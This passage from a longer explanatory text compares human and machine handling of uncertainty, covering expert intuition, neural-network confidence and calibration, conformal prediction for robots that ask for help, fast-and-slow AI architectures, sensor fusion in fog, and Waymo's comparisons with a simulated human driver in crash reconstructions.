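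According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence doesn't help much in telling good intuitions from bad ones, because both can feel equally right. They think experts are better at noticing when something in the outside world doesn't fit. This is a problem for theories in which a weak feeling of rightness prompts further thought, and it suggests that experts would do better to watch for anything that contradicts their expectations, as the commander in the burning house did.

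Kahneman and Klein also cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgement with simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas do better where cues are weak, because they use the cues consistently, and where cues are so reliable that people make errors mainly through lapses of attention.

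### Drivers and failed sensors

Kahneman and Klein say little about driving, but their two conditions give different answers for different parts of it.

| Task | Are there reliable cues? | Does the driver get practice with clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane | Yes | Yes, continuously |
| Braking smoothly on a dry road | Yes | Yes, many times a day |
| Judging whether a van hides a child | Some, such as a school gate | Rarely, and an uneventful trip can mislead |
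| Responding to a sensor fault that sets off a warning | Yes, if the warning is reliable | Hardly ever |
| Noticing a sensor fault that sets off no warning | Often none | Hardly ever |

Years of experience should therefore make a driver's intuitions trustworthy about steering but much less so about hidden pedestrians. Like the typhoid doctor, a driver can also bring about what she predicts. If she expects pedestrians to give way and keeps up her speed, she forces them to wait, which seems to confirm that she was right.

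People have almost nothing to learn from when sensor failures are rare. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving, someone who drives 300 hours a year would meet it about once every 333 years. Pilots have the same difficulty with faults like the one on Air France 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 4,000 hours a year, would meet the car fault about 120 times a year. Its operator could use those cases to train people in a simulator or to improve the software, which also needs similar cases to learn from. Simulator practice helps only if the simulated fault looks like the real one.

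Engineers can also create cues where there were none. A radar covered in mud may report an empty road, but if the software compares it with the camera, a lorry that only the camera detects is a sign that one of them is wrong. These warnings have to be right often enough to be worth heeding, because drivers will learn to ignore them if nine in ten are false.

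## Tests of whether machines recognise and handle doubt

Comparing a muddy radar's readings with a camera's reveals a fault only when the two disagree. A car's software must also estimate how reliable a single sensor reading is, usually from the confidence score that a neural network produces with its answer.

### Where a network's confidence comes from

A network that classifies objects gives a score to each class it knows. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

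*pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)*

Here *zₖ* is the score for class *k*, and the sum runs over all the classes. If a network's only classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist, and it gives an object scores of 0, 1 and 4 respectively, softmax assigns 94% confidence to cyclist.

If the camera then sees a police horse, the network has no class for it, but the three probabilities still have to add up to 100%. Low scores for all three classes don't reduce the confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −6, −5 and −2 also give 94%. Doubling the original scores doubles the differences, which raises the confidence to 99.7%. In 2019 Matthias Hein and two colleagues proved that, for a common type of network, scaling almost any input up without limit drives the confidence towards 100%.

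The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides every score by a constant chosen on held-out data. A constant of 2 would turn the 94% into 74%. This can correct overconfidence on familiar kinds of input, but it lowers the confidence for both the cyclist and the horse, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

Networks can also be underconfident. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) tested nine small open models from other developers on choosing actions in the video game Doom. Three agreed with a rule-based judge about 59% or 60% of the time, yet gave their chosen answers an average probability of only 31% to 42%.

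He also measured how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. He used the same score as for the two drivers earlier, where guessing gets 50% and driver A got 81%. Five of the models had similar accuracy, but their scores ranged from 60% to 89%, and the two most accurate models scored lowest. Part of that spread came from the order of the game's options, and shuffling the options narrowed it.

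The model that scored 89% did so mostly by telling kinds of situation apart. Its confidence was high in fights, which it handled well, and low when deciding when to leave, which it handled badly. Within one kind of situation, its score fell to 52%. A car with this kind of confidence might correctly be less confident in fog but unable to identify which foggy images it had misread.

### Asking more than once

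An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to agree on input that resembles their training data and to differ on input that doesn't.

Suppose five networks all put the probability of a pedestrian at 55%. Their agreement suggests aleatoric uncertainty, meaning that the image itself is ambiguous. If they instead give 95%, 90%, 60%, 20% and 10%, the average is still 55%, but the disagreement suggests that their training didn't determine the answer. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for an even choice between two. The average prediction of 55% has an entropy of 0.99 bits, while the entropies of the five differing predictions average 0.58 bits. Engineers use the difference of 0.41 bits, which comes from the disagreement, as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

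Monte Carlo dropout estimates doubt using a single network. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which stops the network from depending too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on, the network gives a slightly different answer each time it processes the same image, and a wider spread of answers indicates more doubt.

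Both methods take extra computing time. Thirty passes of 20 milliseconds each take 0.6 seconds when run one after another, and a car at 17 mph travels 4.6 metres in that time. Hardware that runs the passes in parallel avoids most of the delay. A harder problem is that networks trained on the same data share its gaps. If no training image contained a horse, all five networks in an ensemble may classify a horse as a cyclist, just as two sensors can fail in the same fog.

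### Detecting unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag images unlike the network's training data before anyone relies on the classification. The simplest detectors flag images that the network classifies with low confidence, so they miss unfamiliar images that it classifies with high confidence. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of its training images.

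Researchers often report the share of familiar images a detector wrongly flags when they set it to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. If that share is 5% and one camera frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 500 will be real, and a camera taking ten frames a second will raise a false alarm about every two seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would cut the number of false alarms if errors in successive frames were fairly independent, but they often aren't, because successive frames look alike.

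A system may also handle an unfamiliar scene perfectly well. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) allow for this in the measure of doubt they propose in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Theirs also looks up recorded demonstrations by an expert, and sometimes finds unhelpful ones. They train a small add-on to predict how far the robot's chosen movement will be from the expert's. During training they feed in demonstrations of the wrong task, but the add-on learns to report high uncertainty only if these make the robot's movement worse. The method requires expert movements to learn from, and the add-on may be wrong about new kinds of scene because it was trained on past mistakes.

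### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that should include the right one, rather than a single confident answer. Its best-known use in robotics is in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's example, somebody tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds an option E for anything not listed. The program uses the probability the model gives each letter as the model's confidence in that option.

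To calibrate the system, the researchers collect scenarios in which they know the right answer. For each one they record

*κ = 1 − confidence in the right answer*

and sort the results. With 400 scenarios and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 361st smallest value, because 0.9 × 401 is 360.9, rounded up. If that value is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.25. With confidences of 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.3 for the metal one, both stay in the set and the robot asks which to use. If only one option remains, it acts.

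The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time in new scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. This holds even if the language model is poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets and leads to more requests for help. In the basic form of the guarantee, the 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. To be 99% sure of reaching 90% with the one calibration set they have, they must calibrate to a stricter level, about 93% in this case.

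The guarantee holds only on average. If one scenario in twenty is foggy, a system could include the right answer 92% of the time in clear weather and 52% of the time in fog and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee no longer holds if the robot moves somewhere unlike the places where the researchers collected their scenarios. Recalibrating helps, but someone first has to notice that conditions have changed.

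Tasks with several steps cause another problem, because what a robot does now affects what it sees next. If the robot's set of possible answers has a 90% chance of including the right one at each of ten steps, and the errors are independent, only about 35% of tasks will have the right answer in the set at every step. Ren and colleagues therefore score a whole task by the step at which the model is least confident in the right answer, then calibrate on whole tasks. Later work found that conformal prediction without such a correction falls short in long tasks. *ENCP* (2026) reports that the uncorrected method missed its targets in navigation, and *INSIGHT* (2025) treats the method as a useful diagnostic for vision-language-action models but calls for methods designed for actions that unfold over time.

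### Fog, rain and darkness

Bad weather can degrade both the image and the network's estimate of how reliable the image is. In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested automatic emergency braking in cars with simulated rain on their windscreens. The cars hit a stationary vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. Those models are now dated, but the test was independent of their makers and measured whether the cars stopped, which matters more than how many objects a network labels correctly.

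One approach is to trust each sensor less when its data look poor. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), Mario Bijelic and colleagues recorded more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe with cameras, radar, lidar and an infrared camera. Their network weights each sensor's data by its entropy, which here measures how much detail the data contain, so a camera image whitened by fog has less influence. They trained it on clear weather and tested it in fog and snow. This method is close to the precision weighting described earlier, but detail is an imperfect guide to reliability, because a clean image of an empty, snow-covered field also contains little detail.

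A network that is well calibrated in clear weather may not be in fog. If nine in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right on dry days but only seven in ten are right in fog, a single temperature setting for scaling its confidence can't be right for both. Engineers could fit a setting for each kind of weather, but the car would then need to recognise the weather, and fog can thicken within seconds.

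### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar. The companies disagree about cost and about whether extra sensors reduce or increase doubt.

In August 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because when their readings conflict with the cameras', the software has to choose between them. The earlier calculations partly support him, since a second sensor can make decisions worse if it shares the first one's errors or the software weights it wrongly. Cameras also read signs, traffic lights and gestures, which radar can't, and people drive mainly by sight.

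Software can learn when to trust each sensor more, and removing one of two sensors also removes the warning they give when they disagree. Lidar measures distance directly, so it can detect a horse 20 metres ahead as a solid object even if the network has no category for horses. A camera system usually has to infer that distance from images, using a network that may not have been trained on horses. Adding cameras doesn't help much if low sun blinds all those facing the same way. People's reliance on sight is a weak argument for using only cameras, because people also crash in fog.

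In a widely watched test by the science communicator Mark Rober in March 2025, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a child-sized dummy in dense artificial fog and again under heavy water spray, while a car with lidar stopped. Critics pointed out that he hadn't used Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software and that a lidar maker had supplied the other car. A handful of staged runs can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

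In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The agency asked whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. That is a better question than which sensors a car has, because a camera-only car that recognises fog and slows down may be safer than a car with lidar that doesn't.

Comparing Tesla's cars with Waymo's wouldn't settle the dispute either, because their software, maps, service areas and human supervision also differ. A fairer test would compare versions of the same system with and without each sensor. Engineers would need to retrain each version, because software built to use lidar would do badly if they simply switched the lidar off.

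### Slowing down and falling back

Once a car recognises that its sensors are unreliable, the simplest response is to slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a reaction time of half a second, a car that can detect obstacles at 30 metres can safely travel at up to about 49 km/h. If fog cuts that range to 15 metres, the maximum safe speed falls to 33 km/h. A car that doesn't detect the change continues at 49 km/h and needs 30 metres to stop, twice the distance it can see.

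In the simulations of hidden road users described earlier, researchers compared their own methods with planners that ignored hidden space. A more demanding baseline would be a fixed rule, such as the 10-mph limit beside parked vehicles mentioned earlier.

A fallback manoeuvre has to work when the normal system fails. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but can be dangerous in a motorway lane, and before pulling over, the car has to check that the hard shoulder is clear. If the car plans its fallback in advance, as the one approaching the hill crest did, it doesn't have to work one out with a blinded camera.

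A self-driving car can also send a person a request for help, but this works less well when many cars send requests at once, as they did during the San Francisco power outage of December 2025.

### Robots that ask for help

Ren and colleagues report that their method reached the chosen rate of task success with 10% to 24% less human help than earlier approaches. Their guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly and the robot carries out the step properly. If the robot asks in 40% of scenarios and the person is wrong in 5% of those, 2% of tasks fail because of wrong answers, which the calibration didn't account for.

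The language models of 2023 are outdated, but later systems keep the same basic design. *ENCP* tests this design on an agent that follows written directions through buildings. The agent asks for help when its set of possible moves is larger than a chosen size.

| Share of moves on which the agent asks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

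The first questions help the most. Up to an asking rate of 6.4%, each extra percentage point of asking adds about 0.9 points of success, but over the last increase in the table it adds only 0.2. The help came from the simulator, which had complete information about the building and the goal and never made a mistake. The researchers also varied the threshold after seeing the test data. They state that their coverage result doesn't extend to runs with help, because each answer changes what the agent sees next.

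An agent that gets the right move from the simulator a third of the time would improve even if it asked for help at random, so a test of whether it recognises doubt should measure how much better it does than random asking. *VLAConf* (2026) tests a simulated robot arm against both random asking and a trigger that always asks at a fixed time. When the robot's confidence is low, an expert program takes control briefly, then the robot resumes. But the analysis ranks runs by the highest risk reached at any point, which a robot couldn't know during a task, so the researchers call it retrospective.

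Liu and colleagues choose their threshold by running whole tasks instead of relying on confidence at each step. They try each candidate threshold on a set of calibration tasks and count the failures. Suppose they want 95% confidence that the robot will fail at most 10% of the time. With 100 calibration tasks, a single candidate passes if the robot fails no more than four. With ten candidates, one could pass by luck, so the test becomes stricter and allows only two failures. The researchers then choose the passing threshold that makes the robot ask least. They can't pick the highest one automatically, because changing the threshold changes what the robot does next and can make it ask more.

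The method completed 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points more of the simulated manipulation tasks than its baseline, and it met the target in most settings. The baseline robot never received help, so some of the gain comes from the expert.

A robot that is unsure shouldn't always ask for help, since the person may have no better information. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) treats the decision as a POMDP, in which the robot has to estimate whether help would speed it up and how skilled its operator is. The robot learns from past requests and from signs such as stalled progress, and aims to ask only when an answer is likely to help. This applies the value-of-information rule described earlier, treating the person as a sensor.

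All of this suits a robot that can stop mid-movement and wait for an answer, but a car in traffic must either keep moving while it waits or stop and become an obstacle.

### Machines with a fast and a slow process

A machine can also pass a problem to a slower part of itself. The most developed example is SOFAI ("Slow and Fast AI"), an architecture from IBM and several universities. A fast solver proposes an answer from past experience, and a separate metacognitive module decides whether to call a slow solver, which reasons about the problem.

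In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that uses a fast and a slow solver to cross a 9 × 9 grid with hidden penalties. The agent considers using the slow solver if it has made fewer than about 200 previous decisions from its current square, is doing worse than usual, or has a confidence of 0.4 or less. It then uses the slow solver only if there is enough time left and the expected result is better. The slow solver makes most of the moves at first, but the fast solver learns from them and makes most of the moves after about 450 journeys. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) report that the combination had lower average penalties than either solver alone and took 58% less time than the slow solver, although the results varied a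 great deal between journeys.

Designers choose the thresholds and can set them leniently. In *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023), the default setting allows the system to accept a plan that achieves only half of its goals. That may be reasonable in a puzzle, but not for a car that has to avoid a child.

*Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) describes a system that checks paths directly instead of relying on confidence. A small network proposes a path around obstacles, and a program tests whether the path reaches the goal without hitting anything. If it does not, a slow optimiser takes over. The researchers also calculated a confidence score, but it did not predict reliably enough whether a path would work, so they did not use it to give the optimiser a head start.

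Across 3,000 simulated problems, the combination of network and optimiser succeeded slightly more often than the optimiser alone and cut the average time from 5.7 to 5.0 seconds. On open layouts the time fell by more than half, but on a long slalom it rose slightly, because the network usually failed and the optimiser then had to solve the problem. The slowest tenth of problems took the combination at least 8.1 seconds, compared with 7.1 for the optimiser alone, so a designer concerned about the longest delays might prefer the optimiser alone. When a faster solver replaced the optimiser, the combination took longer on average than that solver did by itself.

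A check like this is limited by what its map contains, so it rejects a path through a known wall but accepts one past a van with a child hidden behind it. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) also relies on a checker. Its system lets a fast language model retry with feedback and calls a slower reasoning model if the fast one stalls. The tasks were colouring graphs and fixing code, where a program can verify an answer, but traffic has no equivalent check until after the event.

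### When the world doesn't wait

In those tests, nothing moves while the machine computes its answer, but Bailo's *System Switch* keeps Doom running in real time. A fast model chooses a command every half-second, taking about 29 milliseconds each time, and a slower vision-language model runs only when a gate opens. Any of five triggers opens the gate: low confidence three times in a row, barely any movement for five seconds, repeated commands that can't be carried out, the same command chosen again and again, or no new ground reached for 15 seconds.

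With unlimited time to think, the fast model whose confidence was most informative gave the approved answer 56% of the time, and the slow model 69%. Handing the slow model the 30% of decisions with the lowest confidence gave the approved answer 75% of the time, compared with about 60% expected from handing over a random 30%. When Bailo used one set of games to choose the fast model and the share of decisions to hand over, then tested those choices on another set, the gain over random was 13 percentage points instead of 15. It fell to 8 points when the fast model's options were shuffled. For the two most accurate fast models, selecting decisions by confidence was no better than selecting them at random.

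Results were much worse in real time. None of the 33 games reached the exit, with or without the slow model. In the versions where the slow model had some knowledge of the game and its plans were allowed to run, the image behind a plan was typically 9 to 29 seconds old when the plan started. A car at 17 mph would travel 68 metres in 9 seconds.

Bailo also tried keeping the same gate but having it trigger a fixed instruction to explore instead of the slow model. With the fixed instruction, the agent covered as much of the map and opened slightly more doors, but it died 2.7 times per game, compared with 1.3 with the slow model. There were only three games of each kind, so the difference in deaths could be luck. The slow model also misapplied the information that some doors need keys, wrongly concluding in 17 of 25 cases that an ordinary closed door was locked. The game's description didn't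 show whether a door was locked, so the model couldn't have found out by thinking for longer.

Most commercial robots run their reasoning models continuously rather than deciding when to use them. Nvidia's humanoid robot model GR00T N1 (2025) runs a vision-language model about 10 times a second and a fast movement controller 120 times a second. The robotics company Figure reports rates of 7 to 9 and 200 times a second for the corresponding parts of its Helix model. In December 2025, Waymo described a similar division for cars, in which one part of the system combines sensor data for quick reactions and a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead.

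| System | What starts the slow process | Time it takes | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFAI on a grid | Little experience, poor progress or low confidence, then a check of cost against gain | About 9 times as long per journey as the fast solver | Average penalty of 156 | 208 for slow alone, 622 for fast alone |
| Motion planner | The fast path fails a check | 5.7 seconds on average | 85.1% success | 84.8% for slow alone, 36.4% for fast alone |
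| Doom player | Low confidence or lack of progress | 9 to 29 seconds | No game reached the exit | A fixed order to explore covered as much ground |
| GR00T N1 | Nothing, as it runs continuously | Updates about every 0.1 seconds | 76.8% success on a real robot | 46.4% for another robot model |

Nvidia ran the GR00T N1 comparison itself, and the other model differed in much more than lacking a slow process, so the comparison doesn't show what the slow process contributed. Waymo describes how its system is arranged but doesn't give a success rate for the slow part. The developers of the SOFAI and motion-planning systems also tested their own work, although the simple baselines make their results easier to judge. Bailo tested a switch he had built too, but he reports that a fixed rule did about as well on most measures.

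### Are the triggers like human ones?

Some of the methods machines use to handle doubt resemble those of people and animals, partly because their designers copied them from theories about people. A confidence threshold corresponds to a weak feeling of rightness. SOFAI's use of a count of past decisions resembles the way a rat shifts from planning to habit as it gains experience. Since the designers built in the resemblance, it isn't evidence that the theories are right about people.

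The path check is closest to what the fire commanders did when they imagined carrying out a plan before acting on it. The commander on the motorway bridge realised that a standard harness would endanger the woman, however well it had worked before. Similarly, Yan and colleagues' planner rejects a faulty path even when confidence in it is high.

Lack of progress is a cruder signal than the surprise that experts describe. Doom's gate opens after 15 seconds without reaching new ground, whatever the reason. When the smoke at the plastics factory failed to turn white, the commander could tell that something was wrong and also where to look for the fire. A machine could do something similar by predicting what its sensors should detect next and reassessing the situation when the readings differ. It would detect a problem sooner than a machine that waits until it is stuck, and the mismatch might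 show what was wrong.

The surgeons also planned some of their slowdowns before an operation began. None of the gates in these tests triggers slowdowns planned in advance, although a car would need only a map and a clock to follow the school drop-off rule suggested earlier.

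## Experiments that give people and machines the same task

Most of the machine tests so far compared one program with another. Comparing a program with people is harder, because the result means little unless both have the same information and the same goal. The result also depends on which people are tested, since an average driver, an attentive one and an expert set very different standards.

### Searching for treasure

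At Duke University, Chen and colleagues, whose case for satisficing was described earlier, had six people search virtual rooms for treasure. Each room held 30 objects whose shape, colour and texture gave clues to whether they were treasure. Participants learned what the clues meant in 100 practice sessions, then searched without feedback on their answers. Each person searched three layouts under each of three conditions: with no added difficulty, with a charge for information, and in fog.

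When participants had to pay to see each feature of an object, their budget covered 30 features, an average of one per object. The researchers gave the same rooms to two planners that, like the people, didn't know in advance where the objects were. Each planner built a graph of possible routes, found the shortest paths between objects, and chose the order of visits and the number of features to buy for each object together. The planners did better than people on all four measures: distance travelled, information gained per metre, information gained per feature bought, and how well they classified the objects.

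People adapted to the charge. A model fitted to the choices of the better performers suggests that they became more willing to walk for information and less willing to pay for it. They also seem to have planned further ahead, since something they saw influenced their next nine decisions instead of only the next one. But three of the four measures use the same quantities that the planners were designed to optimise, so a participant who didn't mind a longer walk would score badly without making a mistake by her own standards.

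The result was the opposite in fog, where the planners struggled to move or classify anything while people kept searching. When people saw nothing, they followed a wall, covered a room systematically or wandered. When an object appeared, they went straight to it, starting with the nearest if there were several, and often returned afterwards to the wall they had been following.

This is weaker evidence against optimising than it looks, because the planners worked out routes between objects they could see. With no objects in view, they had nothing to plan. In the robot version of the task, visibility was about 1 metre in a room 20 metres square, so a robot could see less than 1% of the floor at once. A planner that assigned a value to looking around, as a POMDP does, could have kept moving to search for objects. The experiment therefore shows that a planner needs some way to explore, but leaves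 open whether human rules of thumb would beat a planner that had one.

### Turning habits into an algorithm

Chen and colleagues wrote the searchers' habits into a program called AdaptiveSwitch. At each step, the robot classifies an object if one is close enough, and otherwise heads for any object it can see. If it sees nothing, it randomly picks one of three ways to explore (following a wall, covering an area or moving at random) and sticks with it for a set number of steps. If that finds nothing, the program makes that method less likely and picks again. Suppose wall-following has a 50% chance and the others 25% each. If an unsuccessful search halves the weight on wall-following, all three become equally likely. When the robot makes a fresh choice after pursuing an object, it is more likely to choose wall-following if it is near a wall, and cannot choose it otherwise.

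On the layouts the participants had searched in fog, AdaptiveSwitch classified slightly more objects than they did and travelled less, perhaps because it applied their own habits more consistently. In six further simulations with artificial fog, it found every object, whereas random movement alone found them all only once and area coverage never did.

The researchers then tested a small wheeled robot in real fog, inside a plastic box about 3 by 1.8 metres. The robot's object detector had learned from clear images, and in fog it could miss a computer that it detected easily in clear air. They compared AdaptiveSwitch with ForwardExplore, a simpler rule that has the robot mostly go straight and turn occasionally or at obstacles. They ran each rule five times in each layout.

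| Objects in the layout | Distance with AdaptiveSwitch | Distance with ForwardExplore | Features identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.43 m | 8.38 m | 13.4 against 12.4 |
| 8 | 8.41 m | 13.45 m | 17.8 against 15.2 |
| 2 | 7.48 m | 11.67 m | 5.0 against 4.8 |

Both rules found every object, but AdaptiveSwitch travelled 23%, 37% and 36% less distance than ForwardExplore in the three layouts. (The paper reports 30%, 60% and 56%, which is how much further ForwardExplore travelled.) The runs in the first layout varied enough that the difference could be due to luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the larger differences in the other two. No person or optimising planner was tested in the real fog, so these runs compare only two rules of thumb.

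The human evidence behind AdaptiveSwitch is also limited. The researchers extracted its rules by inspecting the paths of the top performers among six people, then checked the program's fit against data from the same experiment. It fitted better in every trial than ForwardExplore, the only alternative they compared it with. Chen and colleagues say they wanted strategies that would work on robots and didn't set out to describe people in general. Six participants may be enough for that purpose, since the robot runs test the rules directly, but they are too few to establish how well people search in fog.

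In a desktop experiment in the same paper, people under time pressure had to choose which of two patterns, each with four features, was more likely to be treasure. The model that best described their choices used all four features when they had two seconds, three when they had 750 milliseconds and two when they had 500. The researchers wrote three rules that drop features in a similar way and tested them on a database of car ratings. Under moderate time pressure, all three classified cars better than a method labelled "Bayes optimal". But that method is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent within each class. If some features are redundant, as the researchers say is possible here, it counts the same evidence twice, as fusion software does when it ignores correlated errors.

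### A simulated driver as the opponent

Researchers can't put volunteers through fatal crashes, so Waymo compares its software with a simulated driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). NIEON represents a sober driver who is always looking at the hazard, and Waymo's researchers acknowledge that no real driver is that consistent.

Deciding when the simulated driver reacts is the hard part. In a laboratory, researchers can time a response from the moment a light comes on, but *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that real traffic often has no such moment. The paper describes an approach in which a driver starts with an expectation, such as that the car ahead will keep going, and revises it as surprising evidence builds up. For NIEON, Waymo's researchers mark by hand when that evidence begins and ends in recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. They then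 fit a statistical model that predicts a driver's response time from the length of that interval.

Once the simulated driver reacts, its deceleration builds over about 0.3 seconds to 8.3 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. The simulation also tries swerving left and right while braking. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point out in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that NIEON is scored on the best of these three outcomes, whereas a person has to commit to one. They describe how Waymo used the model as a pass mark in tests before offering driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix. The tests include sensor noise but not sensor failures, which Waymo assesses separately.

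In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared people with an automated driving system in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. All the researchers worked for Waymo, though an outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the reconstructions. A 2022 version of the paper reports the same results, so the software tested is now several years old.

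The comparison covers 36 cases in which another road user did something unexpected and the Waymo car had some chance of avoiding the crash. In 20 of them, the car avoided trouble through ordinary driving, such as slowing early. The other 16 needed urgent braking or steering.

| Urgent cases | Number | Avoided by Waymo's software | Avoided by NIEON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, cyclist or head-on | 7 | 7 | 7 |
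| Intersection | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 16 | 12 | 10 |

Waymo's software also removed 93% of the risk of serious injury in the urgent cases, compared with 84% for NIEON, the simulated driver. Its advantage came mainly from reacting sooner. In three of the six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, it hadn't begun to brake or steer before the impact. But the software avoided only two more of the 16 crashes than NIEON did, and it was no better at avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

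NIEON takes over from the Waymo car at the moment of conflict, so it starts with the car's speed and position. Scanlon and colleagues chose this deliberately to isolate the emergency response. As a result, the comparison doesn't count the 20 crashes that Waymo's software avoided by driving sensibly beforehand as an advantage over NIEON, or count it against the software if it approached a hazard too fast.

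### Santa Monica again

Waymo used this kind of comparison to defend the taxi that hit the girl in Santa Monica. It said the taxi hit her at under 6 mph, while the modelled driver would have hit her at 14 mph, with both approaching at 17 mph. The announcement doesn't include the calculation, but the braking figures for NIEON allow a rough reconstruction. To hit the girl at 14 mph, the simulated driver must have started braking only about 2.1 metres before the impact. If the car braked equally hard, it started about a quarter of a second earlier, which accounts for the whole difference in impact speed.

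Suppose the driver needs one second to react, so that the girl comes into view 9.7 metres ahead. If we change the approach speed but keep that distance, the reaction time and the braking the same, we get the following results.

| Approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | 11 mph |
| 15 mph | 7 mph |
| 14 mph | stops in time |

An ordinary driver who approached 3 mph slower would have avoided the collision. Braking from 15 mph, the limit in the school zone that the car had left about two seconds earlier, the driver would have done almost as well as the car did from 17 mph. With an assumed reaction time of 0.75 seconds instead, the highest speed from which the driver could have stopped in time falls only to 13 mph. On the same assumptions, the car's quicker reaction would have let it stop from 15 mph. These figures are approximate because a slower vehicle might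 have reached the girl at a different point in her crossing.

These figures support Koopman's case for slowing down beforehand, though he accepts that models like NIEON have their uses. He considers a small child appearing between vehicles at drop-off time an ordinary event. He applies the same argument to a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door in January 2026. Zoox said the contact was unavoidable, but if somebody had just parked, a careful driver might have expected the door to open and moved over or slowed down.

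Scanlon and colleagues, who are Waymo's own researchers, had already stated that NIEON doesn't account for behaviour such as managing occlusions, and that the results don't show how well the car avoids conflicts in the first place. They suggested building another model to test that. The January announcement presented the comparison as a demonstration of the car's safety benefit without mentioning this limit.

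The car had plenty of clues that it was near a school. According to the NTSB, it had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned the corner before passing the queue of cars. NHTSA plans to examine how the system is meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether it keeps to speed limits. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Early caution matters because hidden hazards leave little time to react. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) simulated 80 collisions between vehicles that had been hidden from each other, nearly all involving a left turn across oncoming traffic. The vehicles collided an average of 1.65 seconds after coming into view. A typical human response time of 1.3 to 1.5 seconds would leave 0.15 to 0.35 seconds for braking. A driver who brakes like NIEON would slow by only about 1 to 4 mph in that time.

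### Newer models and other stand-ins

The results above involve planners from 2023 and driving software from 2022. Direct tests of people against driving models from 2025 and 2026 on the same foggy or ambiguous scenes are hard to find. The closest recent studies use a model of people or a physics-based standard in place of human participants.

*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a simulated driver with real ones. The human data come from an earlier simulator experiment in Guelph, Canada, in which other cars turned into the paths of 52 people at a junction. Each person experienced three such events, but the researchers used only the first, because response times and collision rates changed once people had learned to expect trouble. That left 26 responses for each of the two kinds of turn. Engineers can reset a machine and put it through the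 same emergency many times, but each person provides only one measurement that earlier events haven't affected.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether current driving models, including vision-language-action models, react to an object inserted in their path. It counts a collision as unavoidable if braking at up to 8 m/s² from the car's recorded speed couldn't prevent it. When the object was half a second ahead, collisions were unavoidable in 22% of cases in one of its two datasets and 28% in the other. Removing these cases barely changed the scores, so unavoidable collisions don't explain the models' performance.

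Like NIEON, this limit takes the approach speed as given. If an object is half a second ahead, a car braking at 8 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) or less. If the car is going faster, the collision is unavoidable by this definition, even if the car should have been going slower.

Comparing a machine with a simulated human can also make the machine look more human than it is. Ganapini and colleagues judged how human-like their fast and slow grid agent was by comparing its routes with those of a mathematical model of human choice, without testing any people on the grid. In that model, attention moves at random between the features of the options while a preference for each option builds up. The agent's slow solver used the same model to choose its moves, so some resemblance was built in.

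A fair test on degraded scenes could show people and a driving model the same video of a drive through fog, stop it before a hazard appears, and ask each to choose a speed. This would measure caution as well as reaction, and a panel of experienced drivers could provide an expert standard. People would need video rather than a still image because they use motion to judge distance and to guess what others will do.

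### Which human?

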